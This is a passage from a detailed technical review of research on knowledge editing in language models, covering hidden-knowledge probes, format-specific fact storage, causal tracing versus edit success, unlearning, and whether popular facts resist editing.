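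In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% when the answer's probability also had to be below 0.01. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answers missing from the samples had been added by hand.

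It is less clear that the models "perfectly know" these answers, as Gekhman and colleagues put it. Choosing among candidates is easier than producing an answer, and some successes will be luck. With five wrong candidates, a random ranking puts the added answer first one time in six, though this is much less likely when a question draws dozens of different wrong answers. The experiment also used only one wording per question. And the probe learned to recognize correct answers from the model's internal states on other questions, so part of its success may come from general signs of plausibility, such as whether a company is the right kind of manufacturer.

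The probe can give a low score even to the answer it ranks first, as an example from the paper shows. Asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. "Volvo" had a probability of 0.012, and "Volvo Buses", the reference answer, did not appear in 1,000 samples. The probe ranked both correct answers above all the wrong ones, which gives the model a perfect score. But the probe's top answer, "Volvo Buses", scored only 0.465, which means the probe rated it slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

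A researcher choosing facts to edit could classify this fact in three ways. It is unfamiliar if judged by the model's most probable answer, which is wrong. It is weakly known if judged by a thousand samples, which include "Volvo", although ten samples would include it only about 11% of the time. It is fully known if judged by the probe's ranking. If an edit then failed, the researcher would see an unfamiliar fact being hard to change under the first classification, but a well-known fact being hard to change under the third.

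## Whether one fact has one place in the model

In a well-designed database, each fact has one record. The questions "What is the capital of France?" and "Is Paris the capital of France?" are both answered from that record, so correcting it corrects both answers. Researchers often call a language model a "knowledge base" by analogy. Calling a particular fact strong, weak or hard to edit also assumes that the model stores it as a single thing. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested this assumption by varying the question format, and concluded that models rely on partly different weights for the same fact in different formats.

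### Facts that arrive in one format but not another

Elhelo and colleagues followed 230 facts through 105 checkpoints (copies saved during training) of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with seven billion weights. The facts covered five relations, with 46 facts for each: capitals, official languages, the countries of landmarks, company headquarters and musicians' instruments. They wrote ten wordings for each combination of relation and format.

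| Format | Example | When the model became competent | Facts that emerged on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | "The capital city of France is" | 70,000 steps | 31.9% |
| Fill in the blank | The same sentence with a gap to fill | 70,000 steps | 47.4% |
| Open question | "What is the capital city of France?" | 85,000 steps | 49.7% |
| Multiple choice | The question with four cities to choose from | 99,000 steps | 72.3% |
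| Negative multiple choice | Which of two cities is not the capital | 868,000 steps | 41.9% |
| Verification | Whether a statement about the capital is true | Last stage of pretraining | 65.3% |

A fact emerges in a format at the first checkpoint where the model gives the right answer a high enough probability. The probability is that of the answer's first token, averaged over the wordings and rescaled so that guessing scores zero, and it must exceed 0.6. The model counts as competent in a format once at least a quarter of the facts have emerged in it. If all formats read the same record, a fact that the model can recall in one format should be available in every other format it can already handle. In symbols,

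$$E(f,t) \le \max\big(E(f,\bar t),\ E(\cdot,t)\big),$$

where $E(f,t)$ is the step at which fact $f$ emerges in format $t$, $E(f,\bar t)$ is the earliest step at which it emerges in any other format, and $E(\cdot,t)$ is the step at which the model becomes competent in $t$. Suppose the model first answers the open question about France at step 90,000 and becomes competent at multiple choice at step 99,000. It should then be able to pick Paris from a list by step 99,000.

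This prediction failed for 47.9% of the 1,031 pairs of fact and format that Elhelo and colleagues could test, and for 50.3% of pairs in a larger model with 32 billion weights. They were lenient towards the single-record view in discarding 175 failures where, by the expected step, the model had lost the fact in the other formats or was no longer competent in the format being tested. Counting those would raise the 47.9% to about 55%. Changing the 0.6 threshold to 0.4 or 0.8 made little difference for the smaller model, but at 0.8 the larger model's failure rate dropped to 33.5%, on about two-thirds as many pairs.

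A model with a single record for each fact could still fail this test if records vary in strength and some formats need more strength than others. For example, picking Paris from four cities is easier than producing it. If a fact has strength 5, and multiple choice needs 4 while completion needs 7, the model will get the fact right in multiple choice and wrong in completion, even though it reads the same record both times. The competence rule doesn't prevent this, because a model can be "competent" in a format while getting three-quarters of the facts wrong.

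The direction of the failures fits this explanation. When a fact had emerged in one of the two multiple-choice formats, it emerged on time in formats other than verification in only 3–42% of cases. For facts that had emerged in a format where the model must produce the answer, the range was 40–90%. Elhelo and colleagues note that choosing an answer may require less knowledge than producing one. The co-emergence test therefore rules out a record that is either present or absent, as in a database, but not a shared record that can be weak.

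### When the best-known fact depends on the format

A second test deals with differences in strength and difficulty directly. If a model had one record per fact, with some records stronger and some formats harder, then a fact that beat another in open questions should beat it by a similar margin in multiple choice. If instead the model does better on France in open questions and better on Peru in multiple choice, fact and format interact. Elhelo and colleagues fitted the equation

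$$\log q_{ftw} = m + a_f + b_t + c_{ft} + e_{ftw},$$

where $q_{ftw}$ is the rescaled probability for fact $f$, format $t$ and wording $w$. Here $m$ is the overall average, $a_f$ is how well the model does on the fact in general, and $b_t$ is how easy the format is. The interaction, $c_{ft}$, is whatever is peculiar to that fact in that format, and $e_{ftw}$ is the variation between wordings.

In the final model, the interaction accounted for 23% of the variance, the facts themselves for 35%, the formats for 3% and the wordings for 39%. The interaction was statistically significant at every checkpoint, and its share grew from 4% early in training to 10% at the end of the main pretraining stage and 23% after the model had learned to follow instructions.

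This is better evidence against a single record than the co-emergence test, but the 23% is hard to interpret as an amount of separate storage. The interaction's share depends on the scale, and is 41% without the correction for guessing. Logarithms also magnify small differences near zero, so a fact at chance level and one just above it can be further apart than a fact the model gets right half the time and one it always gets right. And because the analysis pools five relations with different prompts, verification prompts that worked badly for musical instruments in general would add to the interaction without providing evidence about any individual fact.

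The 39% for wording also counts against the idea of one store per format. If the 23% were evidence of separate stores, the 39% would be equally good evidence of a separate store for each way of phrasing an open question. It seems more likely that some prompts suit some facts better, however the weights store those facts.

### Searching the weights for one fact in one format

Elhelo and colleagues then examined four other models, two from the OLMo-2 family and two from Google's Gemma 2 family. For each fact in each format, they searched for a small set of attention heads (the units that make up a layer's attention part) and MLP neurons (single entries of the key vector $k$) on which the answer depended. To do this, they trained a mask, a list of zeros and ones that marks which components are selected, for 2,500 steps to meet four requirements at once.

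For the fact about France's capital, posed as an open question, the selected components must be necessary, meaning that switching them off reduces the probability of "Paris" to chance. They must also be sufficient. To test this, the researchers replace "France" with placeholder letters and then paste in the selected components' activity from the original prompt, which should make the model answer "Paris" again. The components must also be specific, so neither operation should affect the same fact in other formats or other facts in the same format. A penalty keeps the selection small, and the researchers bar each mask from using components that an earlier mask for the same fact has taken.

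They found such sets in every model. For official languages in OLMo-2-7B, switching off a fact's components for one format reduced accuracy in that format by 29–89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in that format, changed by at most 8%. Pasting the components' activity into a prompt with no subject recovered 69–102% of the lost accuracy. In Gemma 2 27B, the largest of the four models, accuracy on the targeted fact and format fell by 10–93%.

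These masks do not explain the failures in the training experiment. They come from different models, and the search used only facts the model already answered well in every format. This left 22 official-language facts for OLMo-2-7B. Most of the facts that failed to emerge in some format would not have qualified.

### Whether separate masks mean separate stores

A search that favors components specific to one format may find some even if both formats use the same storage. In an invented example, six neurons all contribute to one fact in both formats, and the model answers correctly if their contributions add up to more than 5.

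| Format | Neurons 1 and 2 | Neurons 3 and 4 | Neurons 5 and 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | 3 each | 1 each | 1 each | 10 |
| Multiple choice | 1 each | 3 each | 1 each | 10 |

Switching off neurons 1 and 2 leaves a total of 4 for the open question, which fails, and 8 for multiple choice, which passes. Pasting in only those two gives 6 for the open question and 2 for multiple choice. Neurons 1 and 2 are therefore necessary, sufficient and specific for the open question, as neurons 3 and 4 are for multiple choice. The two masks don't overlap, but every neuron serves both formats. The masks reflect a difference in how much each format relies on each neuron.

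Earlier results from the same kind of search also show that it can return different masks for the same knowledge. In *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023) searched GPT-2 for weights whose removal would suppress small groups of related statements. Elhelo and colleagues adapted this method. Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues ran the search three times on the same statements in the same format, with different random seeds. The resulting sets of weights shared only 3–4% of their combined members. Removing all three sets together raised the model's perplexity on the statements by about 1,980, compared with about 380 for a single set, so no single search had found everything the model used.

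As a control, Elhelo and colleagues scored the masks on wordings and facts that the search had not used, so the sets are more than a quirk of the training prompts. They also repeated the search without forbidding overlap, and the masks still barely overlapped. On average, the neuron sets for two formats of the same fact shared 5% of their combined members, against 0.4% for random sets from the same layers. The 5% overlap is low enough to support some separation, but it is more than ten times what chance would give.

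They also defend their claim against the possibility that each fact sits in one shared store, which each format reads through its own circuitry. If so, damage to a format's circuitry should hurt every fact in that format, and damage to the store should hurt the fact in every format. They observed neither. This rules out a clean division between a shared store and separate circuitry for each format, but not the arrangement in the table above, where formats use the same neurons to different degrees.

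The 5% overlap between formats is hard to interpret without a second search for the same fact in the same format. If two same-format searches shared 40% of their neurons, the 5% would be strong evidence that format matters, but if they also shared only 5%, it would be no evidence at all. Bayazit and colleagues found overlaps of 34–44% between seeds when they masked whole neurons instead of single weights. This weakly suggests the first outcome, but their neuron sets were large and came from a much smaller model. Elhelo and colleagues say they don't know how many sets of components could support one fact in one format, and suggest repeating the search while excluding the components already found.

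Some formats were also harder to separate than others. Elhelo and colleagues scored each mask on a scale starting at 0, which means a complete loss on the target with no side effects. The average was 0.11 for formats where the model produces an answer and 0.21 for those where it chooses or judges one. A mask that only weakly suppresses its target also gets a high score, so the score doesn't measure sharing alone. In Gemma 2 27B, pasting in the fill-in-the-blank components for official languages recovered 45% of the accuracy lost on open questions, which suggests that those two formats overlap considerably.

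#### Reasoning around the damage

Thinking before answering helps models recall many facts they otherwise miss, and Elhelo and colleagues suspected that it does so partly by drawing on weights tied to other formats. They switched off the same components and told the model to reason step by step. For landmarks in Gemma 2 9B, removing a format's own components cut accuracy by 20–72% when the model answered directly but only 12–30% when it reasoned first. They also removed, for each fact, the components of whichever other format caused the most harm when removed. This cut accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers and by 11–31% for answers after reasoning.

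Both results fit their hypothesis, but one would expect them even if reasoning used no format-specific store. The search trained each mask to damage direct answers in one format and spare them in the others, and its objective did not include reasoning. Reasoning should therefore suffer less than direct answers from the intended damage and more from the side effects. It is safer to conclude that a model that can no longer give an answer directly may still reach it by writing a few sentences first, so a test of direct answers can overstate how much of a fact someone has removed.

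### Where tracing points and where edits work

Editors had assumed for some time that it pays to know where a fact is. ROME's middle layers came from the damage-and-restore test known as causal tracing. The size of a tracing effect is

$$\frac{p(o \mid \text{damaged, state restored}) - p(o \mid \text{damaged})}{p(o \mid \text{intact}) - p(o \mid \text{damaged})}.$$

For the Space Needle, one model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 with the prompt intact and 0.001 with the subject damaged. If restoring a state raised this to 0.462, it would recover half of the lost probability, an effect of 0.5. These states are activations, the temporary values the network computes as it reads a prompt. The measure therefore shows where information about Seattle is present during the computation. The weights that supply the information may be elsewhere, and so may the best place to make a change.

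*Does Localization Inform Editing?* compared tracing effects with ROME's success for 652 facts that GPT-J answered correctly. Tracing placed many of the facts outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, but editing the usual layers still worked. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of its edit was −0.13, and it was near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

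Those percentages are hard to interpret because ROME scored above 96% at every tested layer except the last. That left little variation for tracing to predict, and much of the variance explained by the layer was presumably the difference between the last layer and the rest. But the result doesn't depend on these high scores. On rephrased prompts, where the layer explained only 27.9% of the variance, tracing added 2.4 points. It also added little when the task was to erase or strengthen a fact, or when the analysis used only the 74 facts whose effects were concentrated in a few layers. The largest gain in predicting success on the edited prompt was 3.2 points, for an artificial task designed to resemble tracing.

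To explain this, the researchers suggest that many layers could hold a fact and some happen to hold it. Each layer adds information to a running total, so a strong enough change in one layer can override what the others add. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) also finds signs that editing a fact can succeed at more than one layer. It uses gradients instead of tracing to choose which layers to edit.

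In later work, the traced location of a fact looks less stable. In a few examples from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's link to Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for general rules in GPT-J, where formulas and verbal descriptions of a rule had their strongest effects in layers 2–4 and worked instances in layers 13–15. This is weaker evidence about single facts, because a worked instance is not just a rewording of a formula.

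#### Facts with a known location

All of these studies have to guess where the fact is stored. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *LACUNA* by choosing the location in advance. They trained two OLMo models on invented people's email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licences. Whenever the training text was about those people, they let only a randomly chosen set of weights change. They then applied unlearning methods (training meant to remove a fact without replacing it) and checked which weights had changed.

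Their score is the probability that a random weight from the chosen set looks more altered than a random weight from outside it, so 0.5 is chance. On email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, although it suppressed the addresses almost as well as a method that was given their location in the model. The method given the location scored 0.915, and more of its removals lasted when the researchers trained the model further on other people's details. But for phone numbers and driver's licences, the two methods' removals lasted equally well.

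AlphaEdit was among the methods with near-chance scores, even within the components it can edit. The test was hard for AlphaEdit because it alters whole weight matrices, while the targets were individual weights scattered at random, an arrangement that ordinary training may never produce. Still, because the weights holding the facts were known, the experiment shows what tracing could only suggest, that a method can stop a model from giving a fact while hardly singling out the weights that hold it.

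### Routes to a fact in diffusion models

Most language models process text from left to right, so their representation of a subject cannot depend on the words after it. Masked diffusion language models fill in hidden words anywhere in a text and can use context on both sides. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compared tracing results with edit success across groups of layers in two of these models. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked over a much wider range of layers than tracing indicated. Even the LLaDA correlation is between averages over many facts, so it doesn't show that tracing an individual fact would help anyone edit it.

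*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) found that the first attention layer of a diffusion language model mixes the wording of the relation into the position of whichever entity is visible. The next few MLP layers use the result as the key for looking up the fact. "The Space Needle is in the city of" and a rewording of it therefore produce different keys, and a question that starts from Seattle produces a third.

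This matters because of how locate-then-edit methods work. If an editor installs a new value at key $k_*$, a question with key $k$ triggers the fraction

$$\alpha(k) = \frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

of the change. In LLaDA, an edit made only in the forward direction had an average $\alpha$ of about 0.6 for rephrased questions and 0.08 for reversed ones. It left accuracy on reversed questions at 22.5%, against 22.4% with no edit. Guo and colleagues then fitted the edit to many partly hidden versions of the same statement, in both directions. Accuracy on reversed questions rose to 63.2% in LLaDA and 83.6% in Dream. On CounterFact, using more versions in the forward direction alone raised rephrased-prompt success from 53.7% to 67.9% in LLaDA and from 72.1% to 99.2% in Dream.

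The details are specific to diffusion models, since left-to-right models build their keys differently. But the comparison keeps the model and the facts fixed and changes only how many routes to each fact the edit covers. The same fact can therefore look hard or easy to change depending on which prompts the editor chooses.

### Editability as a property of a fact

If a model kept each fact in one record, how easily the fact can be edited could be a property of that record, and any sound method would measure it. The evidence is too weak to show that models keep a wholly separate record for each format, but it is enough to make a score from one format a poor guide to the others. Elhelo and colleagues warn that an edit aimed at one format may leave the fact intact in the rest, but they switched components off and did not edit anything. An edit adds a new answer, which might carry over to formats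 whose original components it never changed. Testing this would require editing facts through one format and checking them in all six.

ROME can succeed in layers where tracing finds little sign of the fact. An easy edit therefore doesn't show that the model held the fact loosely, and it may not have altered the original association at all. Old answers that return after an edit are separate evidence on this point. A failed edit doesn't show that the fact was deeply stored either, because another layer or a wider set of prompts might have worked.

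Strongly held facts could still be hard to edit with a given method at every layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested whether a fact's location predicts editing success, not whether its retrieval strength does, and its sample contained only facts that GPT-J already answered correctly. To show that strength matters, an experiment would have to vary it while keeping the method, layer and edit prompt constant, then check that the same facts are still hard to edit when the question format changes.

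## Evidence that popular facts are harder to edit

The main evidence that popular facts are harder to edit comes from *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*. In that paper, Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024) concluded that models memorise popular facts better and recall them more easily, and that these facts are harder to edit robustly. Popular facts were almost as easy to change as any others when the model was tested on the exact prompt used for the edit, and the difference appeared only when the wording changed. Most of the experiments used the seven-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2, a model several generations old that Meta released in 2023.

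### Page views, links and paths

Ma and colleagues measured popularity in three ways. For the fact (France, capital, Paris), they would count the monthly views of the Wikipedia article on France and the links attached to France in Wikidata, a public database of connected entities. They would also count the two-step paths between France and Paris in Wikidata, such as the one through the region of Île-de-France. They call the path count "co-occurrence" because it is meant to capture how readily one entity brings the other to mind, though it doesn't measure how often the two appear together in text.

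Page views and link counts measure the popularity of a fact's subject rather than of the fact itself. Millions of people may read about France without learning when its national mint was founded. Only the path count involves the object. The link count also covers more than links, because the published Wikidata query has no filter and so returns an entity's names and descriptions in every language along with its links to other entities.

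Different measures of an entity's popularity agree only loosely. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, compared three measures for 35,868 entities: Wikipedia page views, mentions in a sample of Wikipedia text, and the number of facts in their own database that have the entity as their object. The rank correlations between the measures were 0.24 to 0.35. Sorting the same facts by different measures could therefore produce quite different "popular" groups.

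### How obscure the standard test facts are

CounterFact and zsRE, the two standard test sets for editing, tend to cover obscure subjects. Ma and colleagues compared them with TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two widely used sets of general-knowledge questions. The editing sets had more entities with roughly 100 to 1,000 page views a month, and the question sets had more with 10,000 to 100,000. The question sets also had more entities with many links and paths.

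The models often could not recall the facts chosen for editing. Ma and colleagues asked three unedited models for the original CounterFact answers, first with the prompt alone and then with an instruction and some worked examples.

| Unedited model | Original answer on the direct prompt | Original answer with examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 18.2% | 34.5% |
| GPT-J | 29.5% | 47.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 31.8% | 57.0% |

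Some failures on the direct prompt happen because the model gives the wrong kind of answer, not because it can't recall the fact. A model can continue "The Space Needle is in" with "the heart of the city", which is true but counts as wrong. The examples show the model what kind of answer to give, and they raised Llama 2's score by 25 points, but it still didn't recall 43% of the facts.

Ma and colleagues also compared the perplexities of the original and new objects before any edit. In 16.22% of CounterFact cases and 43.31% of zsRE cases, the original object did not have a lower perplexity than the new one under Llama 2. (An appendix gives 15.08% and 35.65% instead, without explaining the difference.) An edit has little to change in these cases, so an average over either test set could make editing look easier than it would be for the facts people usually ask about.

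There is good evidence that the test sets are made up of obscure facts, since checking this only requires counting. This would bias the results of editing experiments if popularity, or something correlated with it, makes edits harder.

#### Popularity as a stand-in for strength

In Ma and colleagues' data, popularity was a weak guide to how strongly models held facts, which casts some doubt on the idea that popular facts are harder to edit because models hold them more strongly. They calculated the rank correlation between popularity and recall separately for each relation, and most values fell between 0.1 and 0.3. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variance in ranks. A few relations had negative correlations. For "is a member of", for example, Llama 2 always answered "FIFA".

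Scoring recall as either right or wrong limits how high the correlation can go, but not enough to explain these low values. If the model recalled exactly the more popular half of the facts, the correlation would still be about 0.87. A fairer objection is that one prompt is a poor measure of retrieval strength, so the true correlation between popularity and retrieval strength may be higher than the measured one.

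Some newer models also recall more about popular entities. *Beyond Questions* (2026) divided 600 entities into three equal groups by their number of Wikidata statements. GPT-5.4 recalled 34% of the reference facts for the least popular group, 34% for the middle one and 47% for the most popular. DeepSeek V3.2 recalled 35% for the least popular group and 47% for the most popular. Llama 4 Scout recalled about 9% in every group, so an entity's popularity would be almost no help to an editor in predicting which facts that model holds.

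### How edits fare when the wording changes

Ma and colleagues changed one fact at a time and let the edited model write out its answer. An edit passed if the new object appeared in the first sentence. This test is stricter than CounterFact's usual one, which compares the probabilities of the new and original objects. Ma and colleagues separately counted how often the original object appeared, which they called reversion.

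One CounterFact edit changes the language of the Dehkhoda Dictionary from Persian to Russian. The direct prompt is "The language of Dehkhoda Dictionary is". In harder versions, the model fills a blank in the middle of a longer sentence (a cloze question), or first reads about 300 words of the dictionary's Wikipedia article with "Persian" removed, or both. The table gives the share of answers containing the new object, followed by the share containing the original.

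| Prompt (CounterFact, Llama-2-7B-chat) | ROME | MEMIT | In-context edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 99.9% / – | 99.9% / – | 99.7% / – |
| Rephrased | 74.7% / 2.2% | 78.2% / 2.0% | 98.0% / 1.3% |
| Cloze | 66.7% / 8.1% | 73.4% / 5.5% | 97.8% / 16.8% |
| Direct, after related text | 55.7% / 26.3% | 81.2% / 14.5% | 93.2% / 8.2% |
| Cloze, after related text | 24.7% / 24.8% | 43.9% / 15.7% | 98.3% / 15.9% |
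| User doubts the answer | 16.9% / 40.7% | 24.2% / 33.9% | 1.3% / 49.3% |

ROME's success fell from 99.9% to 24.7% when the test used cloze questions after related text, although the fact, the model and the edit stayed the same. The original object appeared in 24.8% of these answers, so at least half contained neither the original object nor the new one.

Reversion rates over a whole test set can also understate the rate for facts a model knows, because a model is unlikely to revert to an answer it would never have given. Llama 2 recalled 57.0% of the original CounterFact answers when given examples. If only those facts can revert, the 24.8% of all facts that reverted make up about 44% of those that could.

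Results varied widely by method. After related text, MEMIT still succeeded on 81.2% of direct prompts, 25 points more than ROME. The in-context edit did better still, unsurprisingly, since the new fact is in the prompt every time. SERAC, which keeps its edits outside the model, scored 97.9% on rephrased prompts but 1.4% on cloze questions, largely because its classifier did not recognise the cloze questions as being about an edited fact.

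The last row of the table is weaker evidence of how models store facts. Ma and colleagues used two prompts to raise doubts. One insisted that the edited answer was wrong. The other stated the original answer and then added an apology, as though the model had already agreed. A chat model that gives in to these prompts may just be deferring to the user, and the in-context edit's drop to 1.3% also suggests this.

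#### Fifty conversations with an edited model

In a separate test, GPT-4 played a user chatting with Llama 2 about 50 facts from MQuAKE that MEMIT had successfully changed. GPT-4 approached each fact through related topics over at most five turns. Human annotators who read the transcripts found that the model reverted to the original answer in 38% of the conversations, and in another 22% it took back the new answer and settled on neither. One edit made Richard Dawkins the author of *Misery*, a Stephen King novel, and the model became confused about who wrote it when the conversation reached Dawkins's career as a biologist.

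The annotators also found obvious fabrications in 78% of the conversations. In 16%, the model claimed that a real person or thing was fictional.

These rates are rough. The 38% figure represents 19 of 50 conversations, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 52%. GPT-4 was also not a typical user. It was instructed to provoke a contradiction and to end by asking which of the two answers was right, which would show the model the original answer. Ma and colleagues give one example in which the unedited model kept its answer under similar questioning, but they had no control group. They also did not sort the conversations by the popularity of the facts, so the test shows that edited facts can revert in conversation, but not that popular facts revert more often.

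### The drop for the most popular facts

To compare facts by popularity, Ma and colleagues sorted CounterFact into groups by each measure and edited the facts with ROME and MEMIT. They tested the edits on direct prompts and on CounterFact's own rephrased prompts, with no related text. Success on direct prompts fell only slightly as popularity rose, but on rephrased prompts the most popular groups scored well below the average. The success rates in brackets are approximate and assume that the averages are the 74.7% and 78.2% in the table above.

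| Popularity measure | ROME, points below average | MEMIT, points below average |
|---|---|---|
| Page views of the subject | 14 (about 61% success) | 11 (about 67%) |
| Wikidata links of the subject | 21 (about 54%) | 13 (about 65%) |
| Paths between subject and object | 9 (about 66%) | 7 (about 71%) |

The near-constant success on direct prompts is only weak evidence that popularity has no effect there, because a 99.9% pass rate leaves almost no room for an effect to show.

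The text of the paper gives no group sizes or error bars, so it's hard to know how precise the drops are. The most popular groups could well be small, because CounterFact has few popular subjects. If a group contained 50 facts and 60% of the edits passed, the 95% margin of error would be about 14 points either way. With 200 facts, it would be about 7. The 21-point drop is therefore hard to dismiss as noise, but the drops of 7 and 9 points might be noise if the groups were small. All six results are drops, which is reassuring, but they come from the same facts and the measures overlap, so the results are far from independent.

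The popular and obscure groups may also contain different kinds of facts. For example, the popular groups might include more facts about company headquarters, and the obscure groups more about people's native languages. If CounterFact's rephrased questions about headquarters happened to be harder, popular facts would seem harder to edit even if popularity had no effect. Ma and colleagues analysed recall separately for each relation, but they did not report the editing results that way.

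#### Popularity and whether the model knew the fact

A bigger gap is that Ma and colleagues did not separate popularity from familiarity, which is whether the model could already give the answer. In an invented example, edits succeed on 65% of the facts the model knew and 85% of the facts it didn't, however popular the facts are.

| Invented example | Share the model knew | Overall success |
|---|---|---|
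| Popular facts | 80% | 69% |
| Obscure facts | 50% | 75% |

Edits to popular facts score 6 points worse only because the model knew more of those facts. Comparing popular and obscure facts separately among those the model knew and those it didn't would show no difference in either group. Ma and colleagues tested whether the model could recall the original answers, so in principle they could have made this comparison.

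If familiarity explains their result, that would support the idea that strongly held facts resist change, since knowing a fact is closer to strength than page views are. But popularity correlates only weakly with recall, so strength probably doesn't explain the whole drop. If popularity affects editing only through strength, its correlation with resistance to editing is its correlation with strength multiplied by strength's correlation with resistance. Taking 0.2 for the first and a generous 0.5 for the second gives only 0.1. On ordinary statistical assumptions, the most popular tenth of facts would then do about 8 points worse than average, whereas ROME's drops were 14 points for page views and 21 for links. Better measurement of strength or a most-popular group much smaller than a tenth might explain the difference, but something else about popular subjects could also be making their facts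 harder to edit.

### Links that can pull an answer back

One possible reason popular facts are harder to edit is that popular subjects are connected to more other facts. For example, an edit that changes the language of the Dehkhoda Dictionary doesn't change the facts that its publisher is in Tehran and that it is named after the Iranian scholar who compiled it. Both facts suggest that the language is Persian. Such connections may make an edit to a popular subject easier to undo, even if the model held the original fact no more strongly than any other.

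Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, tested whether mentioning something connected to the original fact can undo an edit. They used MEMIT to make 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, then put a short sentence before each prompt. For an edit that turns Michael Jordan from a basketball player into a soccer player, the sentence might mention FIBA, the international basketball federation, which Wikidata links to basketball. An edit passed only if the model's output included the new object (here, soccer) and left out the original one (basketball).

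| What the preceding sentence mentions | MEMIT success |
|---|---|
| No preceding sentence | 90.9% |
| Something linked to the new object | 88.0% |
| Something linked to the subject | 82.2% |
| Something linked to the original object | 72.7% |
| The original object itself | 46.4% |

Related facts can therefore bring back an original answer even when nobody mentions it. Success fell to 72.7% when Park and colleagues used rare, distinctive words linked to the original object, but was 88.0% when they used words such as "English" that are also linked to many other entities. A few distinctive links might therefore do much more harm than a large number of generic ones.

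This makes the rival explanation plausible for Ma and colleagues' popular groups but does not establish it. Park and colleagues put the related word in the prompt, whereas the rephrased CounterFact prompts in the popularity comparison had no related text added, so the connections would have to act inside the model without a reminder. Park and colleagues also did not sort their results by popularity.

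The three measures give mixed evidence that connections cause ROME's edits to fail. The number of links predicted failures better than page views did, which is consistent with that explanation. But the drop was smallest for the number of paths between subject and object, the measure closest to "connections that lead back to the original answer". Wikidata paths may be too crude to capture which connections matter.

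If connections make popular facts harder to edit, accounting for those connections when computing the edit might help. Ma and colleagues added related passages, unrelated passages and dialogues to the short random texts that ROME uses to compute an edit. Success after related text rose from 55.6% to 71.8%. Park and colleagues' method, CoRE, computes each edit with the subject, the original object and the new object in the preceding text, and penalises differences between the model's internal states across those texts. When a word linked to the original object preceded the prompt, CoRE succeeded 83.1% of the time, compared with 72.7% for MEMIT. With no preceding text, the two were almost equal, at 92.4% and 90.9%. At least some of the difficulty therefore comes from computing edits in too narrow a set of contexts, though neither experiment tested whether these changes help popular facts in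 particular.

### Later tests on popular facts

Most later work on popular facts lacks a comparison group or measures something other than whether the edit succeeded. The closest earlier comparison, *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), has the second limitation too. It introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that checks whether an edit also changes the facts that follow from it. For example, if an edit gives someone a new mother, their maternal grandparents should change too. Models did substantially better on these logical consequences for random entities than for popular ones, but they preserved other facts better for popular entities. The suggested explanation is that a change to a popular entity affects more facts, which doesn't depend on how strongly the model held the edited fact.

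Researchers have since run newer methods on the popular part of RippleEdits. *MetaKE* (2026) used it to compare its method with AlphaEdit on Llama 3 8B. *SUIT* (2025) tested 100 popular edits and found that AlphaEdit got 21% of the logical consequences right and MEMIT 19%. Neither evaluation included obscure entities, so the results don't show that popularity is the reason these scores are low.

The results also vary widely between models. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, 44% of MEMIT's edits to popular entities passed the benchmark's initial check in Llama 3, and 99% passed in Qwen2.5. Most of the popular entities have names several tokens long, which made them harder to edit in the diffusion models, the paper's main focus. Long names could therefore also make popular facts look resistant to editing, although Qwen2.5's score shows that they are not always an obstacle.

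Newer methods share the weakness that Ma and colleagues found under changed prompts. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) edited facts that Llama 3 8B already knew. With AlphaEdit, every edit worked on the direct prompt, but the model gave the original answer in 72.5% of cases when it was first given a Wikipedia summary of that answer. The team chose these cases because they were prone to revert, so the figure doesn't measure how often ordinary edits revert. The team also didn't separate popular facts from obscure ones.

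The most recent models tested for the effect of popularity are three Qwen models and Gemma 4 31B, which Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned to change facts. They then checked other facts, up to five links away from the changed one, that the model had previously answered correctly. In all four models, popular facts were more likely than obscure ones to become wrong. This comparison at least roughly controls for familiarity, because the model knew all the facts in it. But it concerns accidental damage, and a fact that is easily damaged by changes to related facts is not obviously hard to replace deliberately. Zhang and colleagues also measure a fact's popularity by how many other facts share its object, whereas Ma and colleagues use the page views and link counts of its subject.

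Pan and colleagues directly compared the success rates of edits to popular and obscure facts, using AlphaEdit and MEMIT on Llama 3.1 and 3.2. They found that edits to famous subjects succeeded more often.

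## Evidence that famous subjects are easier to edit

Pan and colleagues measured popularity by the subject's Wikipedia page views, as Ma and colleagues had done in one of their tests. Edits to famous subjects succeeded 5 to 9 percentage points more often than edits to obscure ones. Edits also succeeded less often when the model already held the answer. This seems to conflict with the first result, because models tend to hold more facts about famous subjects.

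The experiment used about 2,000 questions from RealTimeQA, a collection drawn from weekly news quizzes. Pan and colleagues reduced each item to a question, its subject, the answer and a version of the question rephrased by a person. They then used three methods to edit two of Meta's models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B.

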